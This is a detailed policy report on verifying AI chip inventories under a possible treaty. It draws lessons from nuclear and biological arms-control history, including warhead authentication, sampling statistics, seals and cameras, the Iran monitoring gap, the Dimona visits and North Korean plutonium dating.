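Weighing everything did not solve the problem either. For one batch, the weights before and after dismantling differed by 800 pounds. This was only about 3% of the batch's weight, but it equaled 93% of the weight of all the fissile material recovered from a batch.

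Commission staff thought that only firing a warhead would prove it was real, which they considered neither acceptable nor sensible. They also thought the question mattered less than it seemed, because the US government had already decided that it did not care whether the destroyed weapons were real, as long as the Soviet Union handed over the agreed amount of fissile material.

### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

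Cloud Gap left officials believing that secure verification of warhead dismantlement was "a difficult and possibly insurmountable problem", in the words of the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*. Researchers have since looked for measurements that let inspectors answer one question without learning anything else.

Some methods check attributes, which are properties that any warhead of a certain kind should have. An instrument might test whether an object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more than an agreed amount. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such checks between 1996 and 2002. But a large enough lump of weapons-grade plutonium could pass these checks without being a warhead.

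Other methods compare an object with a template, a measurement taken from an item that the inspectors already accept as genuine. The INF benchmarks were simple templates. A detailed template is much harder to imitate than a list of attributes, but the method fails if the reference item is fake. An inspector could reduce this risk by choosing the reference warhead at random from deployed missiles, since a state would be reluctant to arm its own forces with fake warheads.

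Both methods may require measurements that would reveal the design. An information barrier combines hardware and software to take the sensitive measurement, keep it hidden and show only a pass or a fail, perhaps with a green or red light. The host must be sure that the device won't leak the data, and the inspector must be sure that the host hasn't rigged the result. Field Test 34 gives inspectors reason to hesitate before trusting a sealed box that the host built.

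*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Here the statement is that two warheads are the same. The inspector sends neutrons through a warhead towards a grid of detectors, which would normally produce an image of the inside. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with enough counts to cancel the image.

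Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons reach one detector. The host preloads that detector with 700 counts, so it finishes at 1,000. The host preloads each of the remaining detectors with the number that brings it to about 1,000 too, so the inspector sees roughly equal counts across the grid. If a fake lets 400 neutrons through at the same point, the detector finishes at 1,100. That difference of 100 would stand out, because random variation around 1,000 is typically about 32.

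The host could try to load the detectors so that a fake passes. To prevent this, the host must prepare several sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the reference warhead and which on the item being tested. A set loaded to pass a fake gives the wrong result on the reference warhead. If a cheating host has an even chance of escaping detection in each round, its chance of escaping in all of ten rounds is less than one in a thousand.

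In 2016 Philippe, Goldston and colleagues demonstrated the method in a laboratory, where it distinguished different arrangements of metal cubes. That year Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses gamma rays and a piece of foil whose composition only the host knows. The foil scrambles the signal, but two identical warheads still produce the same result. A laboratory test on mock-ups followed in 2018. No treaty in force uses either method.

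### How many items must an inspector check?

Inspectors can rarely test everything, so they test a random sample. Suppose a warehouse holds N servers, of which d are fakes, and an inspector tests n of them. Each fake has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. The chance that all the fakes stay out is therefore about (1 − n/N)^d. If the inspector is willing to accept a probability β of missing every fake, the number of tests needed is:

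n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

The IAEA uses this formula and rounds the answer up. For a 95% chance of finding at least one fake among 1,000 servers (β = 0.05), the inspector needs to test 59 servers if 50 are fake and 451 if five are fake.

Nobody knows the number of fakes in advance, so the IAEA calculates d, the number it assumes, from the smallest diversion it wants to catch. By the same reasoning, a low threshold for AI chips would require a lot of testing. The draft treaty would start monitoring at 16 H100s, which is only two eight-chip servers. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of two fakes among 1,000 servers, an inspector would have to test 777.

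The inspector also needs to know N, which requires a complete list of the equipment on site. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) considers itemised hardware reports from data centres a sound idea but rates their feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand them.

The formula assumes that an inspector who tests a fake will always recognise it. Suppose the check exposes a fake only one time in ten. Each of the 50 fakes has a 5.9% chance of being in the sample, so its chance of being exposed is 10% of that, or 0.59%. The probability that all 50 go undetected is 0.9941^50, or about 74%. The 59 checks therefore have only about a 26% chance of finding a fake, compared with the 95% given by the formula.

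The inspector would need about 582 checks to get back to a 95% chance of finding a fake. If only five servers were fake, checking all 1,000 would find one just 41% of the time. These figures are too optimistic because they assume that each check has an independent chance of catching a fake. If a forger makes identical replicas and the first one passes, the others will probably pass too.

The IAEA often gives many items a quick test and a few a precise one, which makes it harder for a cheat to choose a safe strategy. Someone who empties a few servers leaves obvious fakes, but a small sample may miss them, so the quick test covers many items. If the cheat instead takes one chip from each of 1,000 servers, no case is empty, but every server is defective and a careful test of any one of them will reveal the missing chip.

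### Switching on a server

Inspectors cannot use the most convincing test of a warhead, which is to detonate it, but they can routinely test a server by switching it on and giving it work. A replica that does not work fails this test immediately, however good its labels are.

Labels are easy to move, so the inspector should verify a chip's identity using a secret key stored inside it. The manufacturer can install the key and keep a record of the matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's record. The number is new each time, so a recording of an old reply will fail the check. This is called remote attestation when the verifier is far away, but it also works in the same room. Recent Nvidia data centre chips already have a version of it.

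The method works only if each chip's private key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that someone who extracted a chip's private key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. A stolen key would also let a cheap processor inside a replica impersonate the real chip. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. If the inspected state manufactures its own chips, it could keep copies of the keys.

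A timed computation avoids this weakness because it tests for computing power, which a stolen key cannot supply. Suppose the inspector gives a chip a random starting number. The chip has to use it to generate two grids of 100,000 by 100,000 numbers and then multiply them, which takes about 2,000 trillion operations. An H100 can do close to 1,000 trillion a second at the low precision common in AI, so it should finish within a few seconds. A processor doing one trillion a second would need more than half an hour.

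An inspector could check the chip's answer on a laptop without repeating the whole calculation. The chip would first send a short cryptographic summary that commits it to one answer. The inspector would then ask for a few randomly chosen entries from that answer and recalculate only those.

A replica could pass either test by forwarding the question to a real server elsewhere, much as the rigged instruments of 1967 measured a hidden sample. The inspector therefore has to disconnect the server from all networks and look for hidden transmitters. Testing the whole sample at the same time also helps, because one real server then can't produce the answers for several replicas.

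| Check | What a fake would need to pass |
|---|---|
| Reading the serial number | The right sticker |
| Weighing or X-raying the case | Similar parts, or broken genuine chips |
| Measuring the power it draws | An electric heater |
| Asking for a cryptographic reply | A stolen key, or a hidden link to a genuine chip |
| Timing a computation on an isolated server | Comparable computing power inside the case |

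A replica that passes the final check has the same capacity as the real server, even if it is not the one the manufacturer shipped. A treaty that limits computing power might accept such a replica, just as the United States cared more about the uranium than about the warheads it came from. An export control officer would still need the cryptographic reply to establish what happened to particular chips.

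Both tests should cover each chip separately. Otherwise a server with half its chips missing might still start up and answer correctly.

Genuine servers sometimes fail too. If 2% of them don't start, an inspector who tests 59 has about a 70% chance of finding at least one that fails. A failed test should therefore lead to a closer look, as an unexpected neutron reading did under the INF Treaty. The inspector could open the case, replace a faulty part or test more servers.

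### What would functional tests cost?

Testing servers in a working data centre would cost little in lost computing time. If a test takes half an hour and a chip rents for $2.50 an hour (an assumed price), testing 59 eight-chip servers costs about $590 in lost rent. The cost rises if those servers belong to a large training run that cannot continue without them, but stopping all 1,000 servers for half an hour would still cost about $10,000, far less than the price of one server. Staff, travel and secure test equipment would probably cost more. Baker roughly estimated that direct inspection costs for AI data centres would be similar to or lower than those that states already accept for nuclear inspections.

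Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle, because an operator will not want an inspector to connect a device to a server that holds a valuable AI model or customers' data. The operator could move the work elsewhere and clear the server's memory first, and the test needs only random numbers. But the operator still has to trust the inspector's device, and the inspector has to trust that the operator hasn't altered the test. Designers of information barriers face the same problem.

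Servers are easier to inspect than warheads in one respect. A warhead's secrets are part of the object, so a more thorough examination tends to reveal more of them. A server's most sensitive secrets are usually in its software and data, which the operator can remove before the test. Inspectors from an exporting country may also be able to get the hardware's design from the manufacturer.

### Boxed and offline equipment

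Servers are harder to verify when they are in boxes. A chip without power cannot respond, so a remote verifier cannot tell whether a server is in storage or has been smuggled abroad. An inspector on site can't easily turn one on either, because an eight-chip server needs roughly eight kilowatts for its chips alone, and some models also need liquid cooling, which an ordinary warehouse is unlikely to have.

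The inspector could bring a test bench with its own power and cooling. If it takes two hours to unpack, connect, test and repack each server, a sample of 59 would take 118 hours, or about 30 hours with four benches. The owner might reasonably object that the testing could damage expensive equipment or affect its warranty.

Much smaller samples are enough to catch the kind of staging that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case. If half the boxes contain non-working replicas, five tests have a 97% chance of finding at least one. If all the boxes do, one test is enough. But the inspector has to choose the boxes from the full list and be able to reach those at the back. Otherwise, the owner could put a few working servers near the door.

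An agreement or export licence could also limit how much equipment stays in storage, by requiring owners to install servers within a set period and counting any that remain untested as unverified. Owners would need exceptions for spare parts and construction delays, which a cheat would probably try to abuse. If inspectors instead send the chosen boxes to a laboratory, they need a way to make sure nobody replaces the contents in transit.

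## Can labels, seals and cameras keep track of equipment between visits?

Testing a server takes time and disturbs its owner, so inspectors would like to avoid testing the same one twice. Nuclear inspectors avoid repeat tests by monitoring an item after they verify it. They seal it, point a camera at it or guard the only way out. If the monitoring has no gaps, the item should still be what it was when they verified it. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge.

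### What an unbroken record saves

Suppose an inspector tests 1,000 servers for half an hour each, which takes 500 hours. If the seals and cameras hold, on the next visit the inspector checks the seals, reviews the footage and tests any newly arrived servers. If they fail, the inspector has to repeat the 500 hours of tests or test only a sample. Even if the record is unbroken, a replica that passed the first test will still count as genuine.

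Gaps in the record can also have innocent causes. If each of 100 seals has an independent 1% chance of breaking by accident in a year, the chance that at least one breaks is about 63%. Inspectors therefore can't treat every broken seal as proof of cheating, and a cheat can pass off a deliberate break as an accident.

If a camera also covers the sealed cabinets and is out of action 2% of the time, the chance of any seal breaking unrecorded falls to about 2% a year. This assumes that seals and cameras fail independently, but a fire or flood could disable both.

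### Serial numbers, seals and tags

A serial number lets an inspector match an item to a list, but it is easy to copy or move. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly needed only a hair dryer to move the labels. A label that tears when someone peels it off would have made this harder, though a forger could still print a new one.

A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but it doesn't keep anyone out. The IAEA's traditional metal seal is a small capsule that closes over a loop of wire. Agency staff mark the inside of each capsule and photograph it before use. An inspector later cuts the seal off and sends it to headquarters, where staff compare the marks with the photograph. This makes it hard to substitute another seal, but the result arrives after the inspector has left the site. Closing one of the agency's fibre-optic seals cuts some of the fibres at random, and the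 inspector can photograph the resulting pattern of light on the spot.

Some tags use the same idea to identify an object. Late in the Cold War, Sandia National Laboratories developed one for missiles, made of clear resin full of tiny reflective crystals. The crystals settle at random, so each tag glitters differently as the light moves around it. To copy a tag, a forger would have to place a great many crystals at the correct angles. But a tag identifies only the surface it is stuck to. A tag on a server case would show that the case was the original, but not whether the chips were still inside.

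### How commercial seals did in tests

Roger Johnston and Anthony Garcia, of the vulnerability assessment team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported in 1997 that the team had defeated all 94 kinds of seal it studied, meaning someone could get past the seal without leaving signs the usual inspection would notice. One practised person with cheap, widely available tools could often do this within minutes. Johnston later moved to Argonne National Laboratory, where the team's total reached 244 kinds of seal with much the same result. Electronic and expensive seals were not reliably better than simple ones.

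These results are stronger evidence against relying on seals alone than against using seals at all, because the attackers had time to practise and no camera was recording them. The team also found that cheap changes to a seal, or better training for the people who checked it, would have stopped many of the attacks.

The seals in these studies were far less reliable than inspectors often assume in their calculations. The IAEA classes a seal check as a yes-or-no test, and notes that inspectors often assume such tests never give a wrong answer. An inspector who relies on seals should still open some of the sealed containers at random and test what is inside.

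### Cameras

A working camera can show that nobody removed an item, provided it had a clear view and recorded often enough. Moving a nuclear fuel assembly takes a crane and a lot of time, so a picture every few minutes can be enough. A technician can slide out a server much faster, so a camera in a data centre would need to record almost continuously.

The inspected party may also try to feed the camera an old recording or block its view. Inspectors' cameras therefore sit in sealed housings and sign their images cryptographically, so altering or replacing a file leaves a trace.

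For AI, Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. They think governments could start immediately if they agreed on access, since this needs no new technology. Operators might object that cameras could film screens or reveal how a cluster is wired. Pointing the cameras only at doors and loading bays would reduce this risk, but the cameras would then miss any tampering inside.

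### The factory gate at Votkinsk

If inspectors can watch every exit from a factory, they can count what it makes without following each item. The INF Treaty allowed the United States to do this at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had similar first stages.

From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant. They could check any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, patrol the perimeter and have up to eight missile canisters opened each year. In 1990 they added an X-ray machine that could image part of a missile through its canister. Before the two sides had agreed on how to use it, the Soviets moved several missiles out without letting the Americans image them, and diplomats had to resolve the dispute. Soviet inspectors had a matching post at a rocket motor plant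 in Utah.

Monitoring continued under START and ended when that treaty expired in December 2009. Under New START, which had no permanent post, Russia had to give notice before a new missile left the plant, and each missile carried a unique identifier that inspectors could check at its base.

Guards at a factory gate can reliably count what that factory ships, but their count doesn't cover a second, undeclared factory. Gate checks also work best for large objects. A missile stage has to leave by truck or railway wagon, whereas an AI chip fits in a rucksack. Someone who carried out one H100 a day would reach the draft treaty's threshold of 16 in just over two weeks, though the chips would need a compatible server to run in. Guards at a data centre would therefore have to search people and toolboxes as well as lorries.

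### Counting the same servers twice

Suppose a country declares 1,000 servers at each of two data centres but has secretly moved 500 from the second to a hidden site. Inspectors count 1,000 at the first data centre on Monday. That night the operator drives 500 of these to the second, and on Tuesday the inspectors count 1,000 there too. They have recorded 2,000 servers, but the two data centres held only 1,500 between them.

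Inspecting both sites on the same day, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants, would reveal the shortage. This works even for material that can't be individually identified, such as uranium powder. But it takes more inspectors, and it fails if the operator can borrow from a third site that nobody is visiting. Arms control treaties dealt with this partly by halting movement. Under START, once inspectors named a base, the host had an hour to stop missiles from leaving it.

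Unique identifiers are a cheaper way to detect equipment moved between sites. If an operator moves 500 servers from one site to the other between visits, and inspectors record every serial number, those 500 will appear on both lists, even if the visits are weeks apart. To hide the move, the operator would have to relabel the servers before the second visit. Relabelling would not help if each chip signed its reply to the inspectors with its own secret key, because the chip would identify itself the same way at both sites.

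The newest hardware is harder to lend. Two people with a lift can move an eight-chip server, but Nvidia's rack-sized systems hold 72 chips, weigh more than a tonne and need liquid cooling. Boxed servers in a warehouse are the easiest to lend.

### How the record broke in Iran

Iran's case shows that the damage from a gap in monitoring depends on what inspectors were watching. Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extra monitoring. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped complying. In June 2022, a day after the IAEA's board censured it over nuclear material at undeclared sites, Iran was removing 27 surveillance cameras, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022).

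The cameras had monitored places such as uranium mines and the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"* recounts a warning from Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, that Iran could now build centrifuges and send them to unknown locations. In World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*, Grossi said that with the cameras removed, the window for reconstructing the record was already "very, very small". He gave the two sides three to four weeks to restore the monitoring.

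The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that the agency lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, their main parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and will not be able to restore it. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants, where they knew of more than 20,000 installed centrifuges, but they could no longer tell how many others Iran had built and kept elsewhere.

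Inspectors continued to check the uranium itself regularly for another three years. They were at the Fordow enrichment plant on 10 June 2025 and at a pilot plant in Natanz the next day. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined later that month. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation.

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when the attacks began, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of those 440.9 kilograms. The agency's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so the material enriched to as much as 60% came to more than ten significant quantities.

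These figures still appear in the agency's 2026 reports, but they describe the stockpile on 13 June 2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), published in June, says the agency cannot provide any information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts. The situation had not improved by November, when Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. Iran says talks on resuming inspections cannot go ahead while the United States threatens further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

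The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. By November 2026, the gap in verifying Iran's material had lasted about 17 months. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) warns that the longer the gap lasts, the greater the risk that the agency won't be able to give assurances about the material. Satellite images have only partly filled the gap. They showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency could not tell from the images what was inside or whether any of it had left, so it asked to inspect the tunnels.

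Even if Iran moved its uranium, that would not prove cheating, because moving it to protect it from bombing looks much the same in satellite images as hiding it from inspectors. On the day the attacks began, Iran's foreign minister wrote that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials. The IAEA replied that Iran had to declare any transfer.

Inspectors never established a baseline for another site, an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

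If inspectors return, they can weigh and analyse whatever uranium Iran shows them and compare it with the June 2025 estimate. The bombing may have buried or scattered some of it, so a shortfall could have an innocent explanation. But inspectors have no total to check the centrifuges against, because nobody outside Iran recorded how many it made after the monitoring stopped.

The same difference would matter for chips. If the cameras at a data centre fail for a month, inspectors can recount the chips and check them against the old list. But a monitoring lapse at a chip factory leaves the list incomplete, and no later count at known sites can show how many chips are missing from it.

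### Identity inside the chip

Manufacturers can give a chip an identity that is much harder to move than a sticker. They can permanently alter tiny fuses in the silicon to store the secret key that the chip uses for remote attestation. Baker and colleagues note that some versions of on-chip security are already common because customers want protection from hackers.

A physical unclonable function, or PUF, derives a chip's identity from random manufacturing flaws. Memory cells differ slightly from one another, so each tends to settle at a particular value, 0 or 1, when the chip powers up. The resulting pattern differs between chips but stays nearly the same for any one chip. With error correction, a chip can turn this pattern into a key each time it starts, so it doesn't have to store the key while it is off.

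Companies already sell smart cards and programmable chips with physical unclonable functions (PUFs). Despite the name, researchers have copied or predicted the responses of some designs. Inspectors also need a trustworthy first record of each chip's responses. If the inspected state controls the factory, it could register chips that inspectors never see.

Neither method protects a chip from an owner who has time to take it apart. Banks have long used small security modules that erase their keys when someone breaks into them. An AI server is harder to protect this way because the air vents or coolant pipes that remove several kilowatts of heat also give an attacker a way in. Scher and Thiergart describe a proposal for a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version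 in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed tamper-proof server enclosures among the things that had to be designed and manufactured.

| Tool | What already exists | What a verifier would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key in the silicon | Recent Nvidia data centre chips | Confidence that nobody has copied or extracted the keys |
| Physical unclonable function | Smart cards and programmable chips | Adoption in AI chips, and a trusted first record |
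| Tamper-responding enclosure | Small security modules for banks | A version that can power and cool an AI server |
| Monitored gate | Guards and cameras working for the data centre's operator | Cameras and records that the operator cannot alter |

### Repairs, resale and upgrades

Equipment in a data centre changes every week, whereas a stored fuel assembly can sit untouched for years. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 148 interruptions caused by faulty chips during 54 days of training on a cluster of about 16,000 H100s. If each fault had required a new chip, about 6% of the chips would have been replaced per year. Many such faults clear after a restart, so the true rate was probably lower.

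If 6% of chips are replaced each year, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 600 a year, or 12 a week. Each replacement means opening a server, breaking any seal on it and taking a chip out through the gate. A dead chip cannot sign a reply, so an inspector can't easily tell it from a replica. An operator could report a working chip as broken, hand over a fake and send the real one to a hidden site.

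The total number of reported failures would give only a rough warning of false reports. If failures occur at random and average 600 a year, the yearly total will typically vary by about 25. An operator could falsely report 50 extra failures and stay within the normal range, gaining three times as many chips as the draft treaty's threshold. Failure rates also differ with age and cooling, so the real room for false reports would be wider.

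Inspectors could close most of this gap by requiring operators to keep failed chips in a sealed store until someone has examined them. The manufacturer could open a sample of the chips to confirm that they were genuine, and inspectors could watch the operator destroy the rest. For chips under warranty, the manufacturer could also confirm that it received the same chips the operator reported returning.

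When a chip is resold, its owner, location and permitted use change even though the chip stays the same. A buyer may also move a server's chips into other machines, so a register has to track each chip separately. Both the seller and the buyer should have to report the transfer, because a report from only one of them signals a problem.

The largest movements of equipment happen during upgrades. An operator replacing a whole cluster may remove thousands of old chips and bring in thousands of new ones within a few weeks. Inspectors would want to be present, as nuclear inspectors prefer to be when a reactor operator changes the fuel. Software updates also matter, because if a chip reports the state of its software, its report will change after each update. The verifier needs a list of approved versions to tell a routine update from tampering.

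Krawec proposes hardware reports modelled on nuclear inventory lists, in which operators must note any changes since the last report. A yearly report from a busy data centre would list hundreds of changes that inspectors could no longer check. Operators would have to log each change as it happened, and inspectors would need to visit often enough to compare the log with the chips in the sealed store.

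## How were disguised weapons sites exposed?

Seals, cameras and gate counts only cover places that inspectors know about. A government can evade them by hiding weapons work behind civilian work, sometimes at sites open to foreign visitors. Israel, the Soviet Union, North Korea and Iran all did this. Evidence against North Korea's account began to emerge about two months after its declaration, but the public did not learn what was under Israel's reactor site until 25 years after the first American visit.

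### The American visits to Dimona

Israel began building a nuclear complex near the town of Dimona in 1958, with French help. It could not hide a large reactor for long, so it described the site as a civilian research centre. It concealed a second plant, which extracted plutonium from the reactor's used fuel, a step called reprocessing. In *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, Cohen and Burr (2025) report that Israel completed this six-storey underground plant by 1965 and used it to make weapons-grade plutonium from 1966. They count eight American visits to the site between 1961 and 1969, and the visitors never found the plant.

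From the start, the hosts controlled what the visitors could see. *Visit to Israel by U.M. Staebler and J.W. Croach, Jr* (1961) reports that the two visitors arrived on a holiday, when only guards and selected staff were present. Their hosts answered questions freely but gave them no documents and allowed no photographs. The hosts also said that Israel planned a small reprocessing plant that could handle one kilogram of fuel a day.

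By 1964 the Israelis said they had indefinitely postponed this small reprocessing plant. According to the *U.S. Inspection Team Report of Visit to Israeli Atomic Energy Installations* (1964), they showed the U.S. team its intended space, which was full of crates. The team spent more than eleven hours at Dimona, always with an escort, and finished by flashlight without entering about ten warehouses and garages. One Israeli demonstrating separation equipment seemed surprised when the team asked how a large room would be used now that the plant was postponed. The team guessed that news of the decision hadn't spread.

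In 1965 the United States asked Israel for better terms for inspecting Dimona: two full days, access to operating records and the right to take independent measurements. Israel's prime minister, Levi Eshkol, refused. *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020), the Jewish Virtual Library's reprint of National Security Archive research, quotes his insistence that the Americans come as "invited guests". Davies (1965), in *Briefing of Dimona Inspection Team*, had written that Israel would allow as much time as the team needed, but the team got ten hours. A memo to the White House, *Dimona Inspection and Need to Implement Initiative to Prevent Nuclear Proliferation*, acknowledged that this was too short for a detailed visit but said the team considered it long enough to judge what was happening at Dimona.

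The 1966 team did a material balance, comparing the uranium delivered to Dimona with the uranium it could find. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1966) lists 40.96 tonnes delivered and 40.98 tonnes accounted for, based on site records and a partial count. The team also identified used fuel by its Cerenkov glow. But it could learn nothing about 80 to 100 tonnes of uranium concentrate that Israel had bought from Argentina, which probably contained more uranium than the whole balance. When inspectors rely on the host's records, the totals can match even if the host has left out a shipment. The team listed deliberate deception as a possibility and judged it unlikely.

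In 1967 the visitors asked to wipe surfaces to collect traces of radioactive material. The hosts refused because the original agreement ruled out instruments, photographs and sampling. The *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1967) nevertheless states that the site had no reprocessing plant, finished or under construction.

Smear samples might not have been conclusive. Israel had told earlier teams that it held 150 grams of French plutonium for research, so traces in the laboratories would have had an innocent explanation. Traces in other buildings, or of plutonium with a different composition, would have been harder to explain.

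The United States also had better information about Dimona than the teams it sent there seem to have used. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) describes a December 1960 US intelligence report, completed before the first visit, which correctly said that Dimona would include a reprocessing plant. In February 1967, Israeli sources told the US embassy that the plant was complete or nearly so. State Department analysts wanted the next team to investigate this claim, but historians do not know whether that team ever heard about it.

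By 1969 senior American officials believed that Israel had the bomb or was very close to it. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) says that the intelligence behind this judgement remains classified, though the known signs included large uranium purchases and work on a missile. The public learned of the underground plant in October 1986, when The Sunday Times published the testimony of Mordechai Vanunu, who had worked there as a technician for nearly ten years (*Revealed*, 1986).

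### Was there a false control room?

Later accounts describe a more elaborate deception, in which Israel built a simulated control room that showed a reactor power below the true level, and bricked over the lifts to the underground plant before each visit. The journalist Seymour Hersh described the bricked-over lifts in a 1991 book and wrote that visitors had noticed fresh plaster.

In *Phone Interview with Edwin Kintner by Avner Cohen and Marvin Miller*, Cohen and Miller (1994) put these claims to Kintner, an engineer who had been on at least two of the visits. He found it hard to believe that the hosts had fooled the team so badly, and did not remember the reports mentioning fresh plaster. "You can't concoct false Cherenkov radiation," he said. But the used fuel at Dimona was real, so its glow could not show whether Israel was reprocessing some of it underground. Kintner's memory is also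 uncertain evidence. He recalled carrying a Geiger counter, although the 1967 report says the terms of the visits barred instruments, and he thought his first trip had been the first technical visit.

Miller told Kintner that Israeli sources had confirmed the false control room. It may well have existed, but the evidence for it is weaker than that for the restrictions and the crate-filled room, which the visitors recorded at the time. The deception could have worked without a false control room, because visitors who could not take measurements had little way to check what the instruments showed.

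### Defectors and the Soviet germ laboratories

The Soviet Union signed a 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that said it developed vaccines and medicines. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections.

The first strong clue was an accident in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a laboratory leak but could not prove it. In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The Spectator (1993) reported that his arrival confirmed the suspicions, though according to an obituary in The Guardian (2001), officials at first treated his information with caution.

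American and British specialists visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts had had time to disinfect rooms and move cultures, and they used up much of each day on meals and speeches. But they could not easily remove parts of the buildings. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the official task was to prevent and treat diseases such as anthrax. Newsweek's *Planning a Plague* reports that the visitors found a chamber for exposing subjects to airborne germs and another reinforced to withstand explosions. Medical researchers may have good reason to study airborne infection, but they rarely need to set off explosives. (Iraq's Al Hakam plant, which posed as an animal feed factory, had equipment that was easier to explain.)

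Senior staff at another institute, in Siberia, had apparently prepared the building more thoroughly than they had prepared some of their colleagues. A junior scientist told a British visitor that the laboratory was working with smallpox, and senior staff contradicted this.

The Soviet government continued to deny everything. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat official who had helped host the visits, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme the same year.

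Physical evidence of what had happened at Sverdlovsk took longer to come out, about 15 years. Two local pathologists had kept tissue from the victims after the security police confiscated hospital records. In 1993 they and their American colleagues reported that the victims had inhaled the anthrax, which contaminated meat could not easily explain. The following year, another study showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Without the defectors or the saved tissue, it would have taken even longer to show what had happened.

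### The age of North Korea's plutonium

North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration in May 1992. The country presented less than 100 grams of plutonium and said all of it came from a single reprocessing run in 1990. It may not have expected inspectors to be able to tell when the plutonium had been reprocessed.

Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then gives the date of the last separation. If R is the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241, the time since separation in years is approximately:

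t = 14.3 × log₂(1 + R)

A ratio of 0.10 means that the plutonium was separated about two years earlier, and 0.16 means about three. Samples from North Korea's plant indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If all of the country's plutonium had come from one run, the samples should have given one date.

The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) states that North Korea's plutonium and waste were inconsistent with each other, with the declared history of the fuel and with a single reprocessing run. These contradictions began to appear in July 1992, about two months after the declaration. To avoid them, North Korea would have needed to falsify the chemistry of both its plutonium and its waste in a consistent way.

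The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing, and the agency said it might be grams or kilograms. The waste could have narrowed the range, because reprocessing more fuel produces more waste, but North Korea had hidden some of it. In September 1992 inspectors briefly visited a suspect building and saw a single storey under military control. American satellite images, which the agency's board saw in February 1993, showed a lower level that North Korea had since covered with earth, and a second, older waste site that it had buried and landscaped.

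North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at either site. It said the sites were military and objected to the agency's use of information from another country. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the two sites remained unexamined. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) warned that demolishing or building over the older site would make its history even harder to verify.

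### What renovation left behind in Iran

After Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA made environmental sampling a regular part of its inspections. Inspectors wipe floors, ducts and equipment with clean cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for particles. A particle of uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram but contains roughly 13 billion uranium atoms. That is enough for a laboratory to measure the proportion of uranium-235 and tell whether someone has enriched the uranium.

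Iran tested centrifuges at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran that passed as a watchmaking business. An Iranian opposition group publicly identified the workshop in February 2003. Iran admitted making centrifuge parts there but denied having used any nuclear material. Inspectors saw part of the workshop in March, but Iran did not allow sampling until August. By then Iran had renovated the building so thoroughly that the inspectors remarked on the changes.

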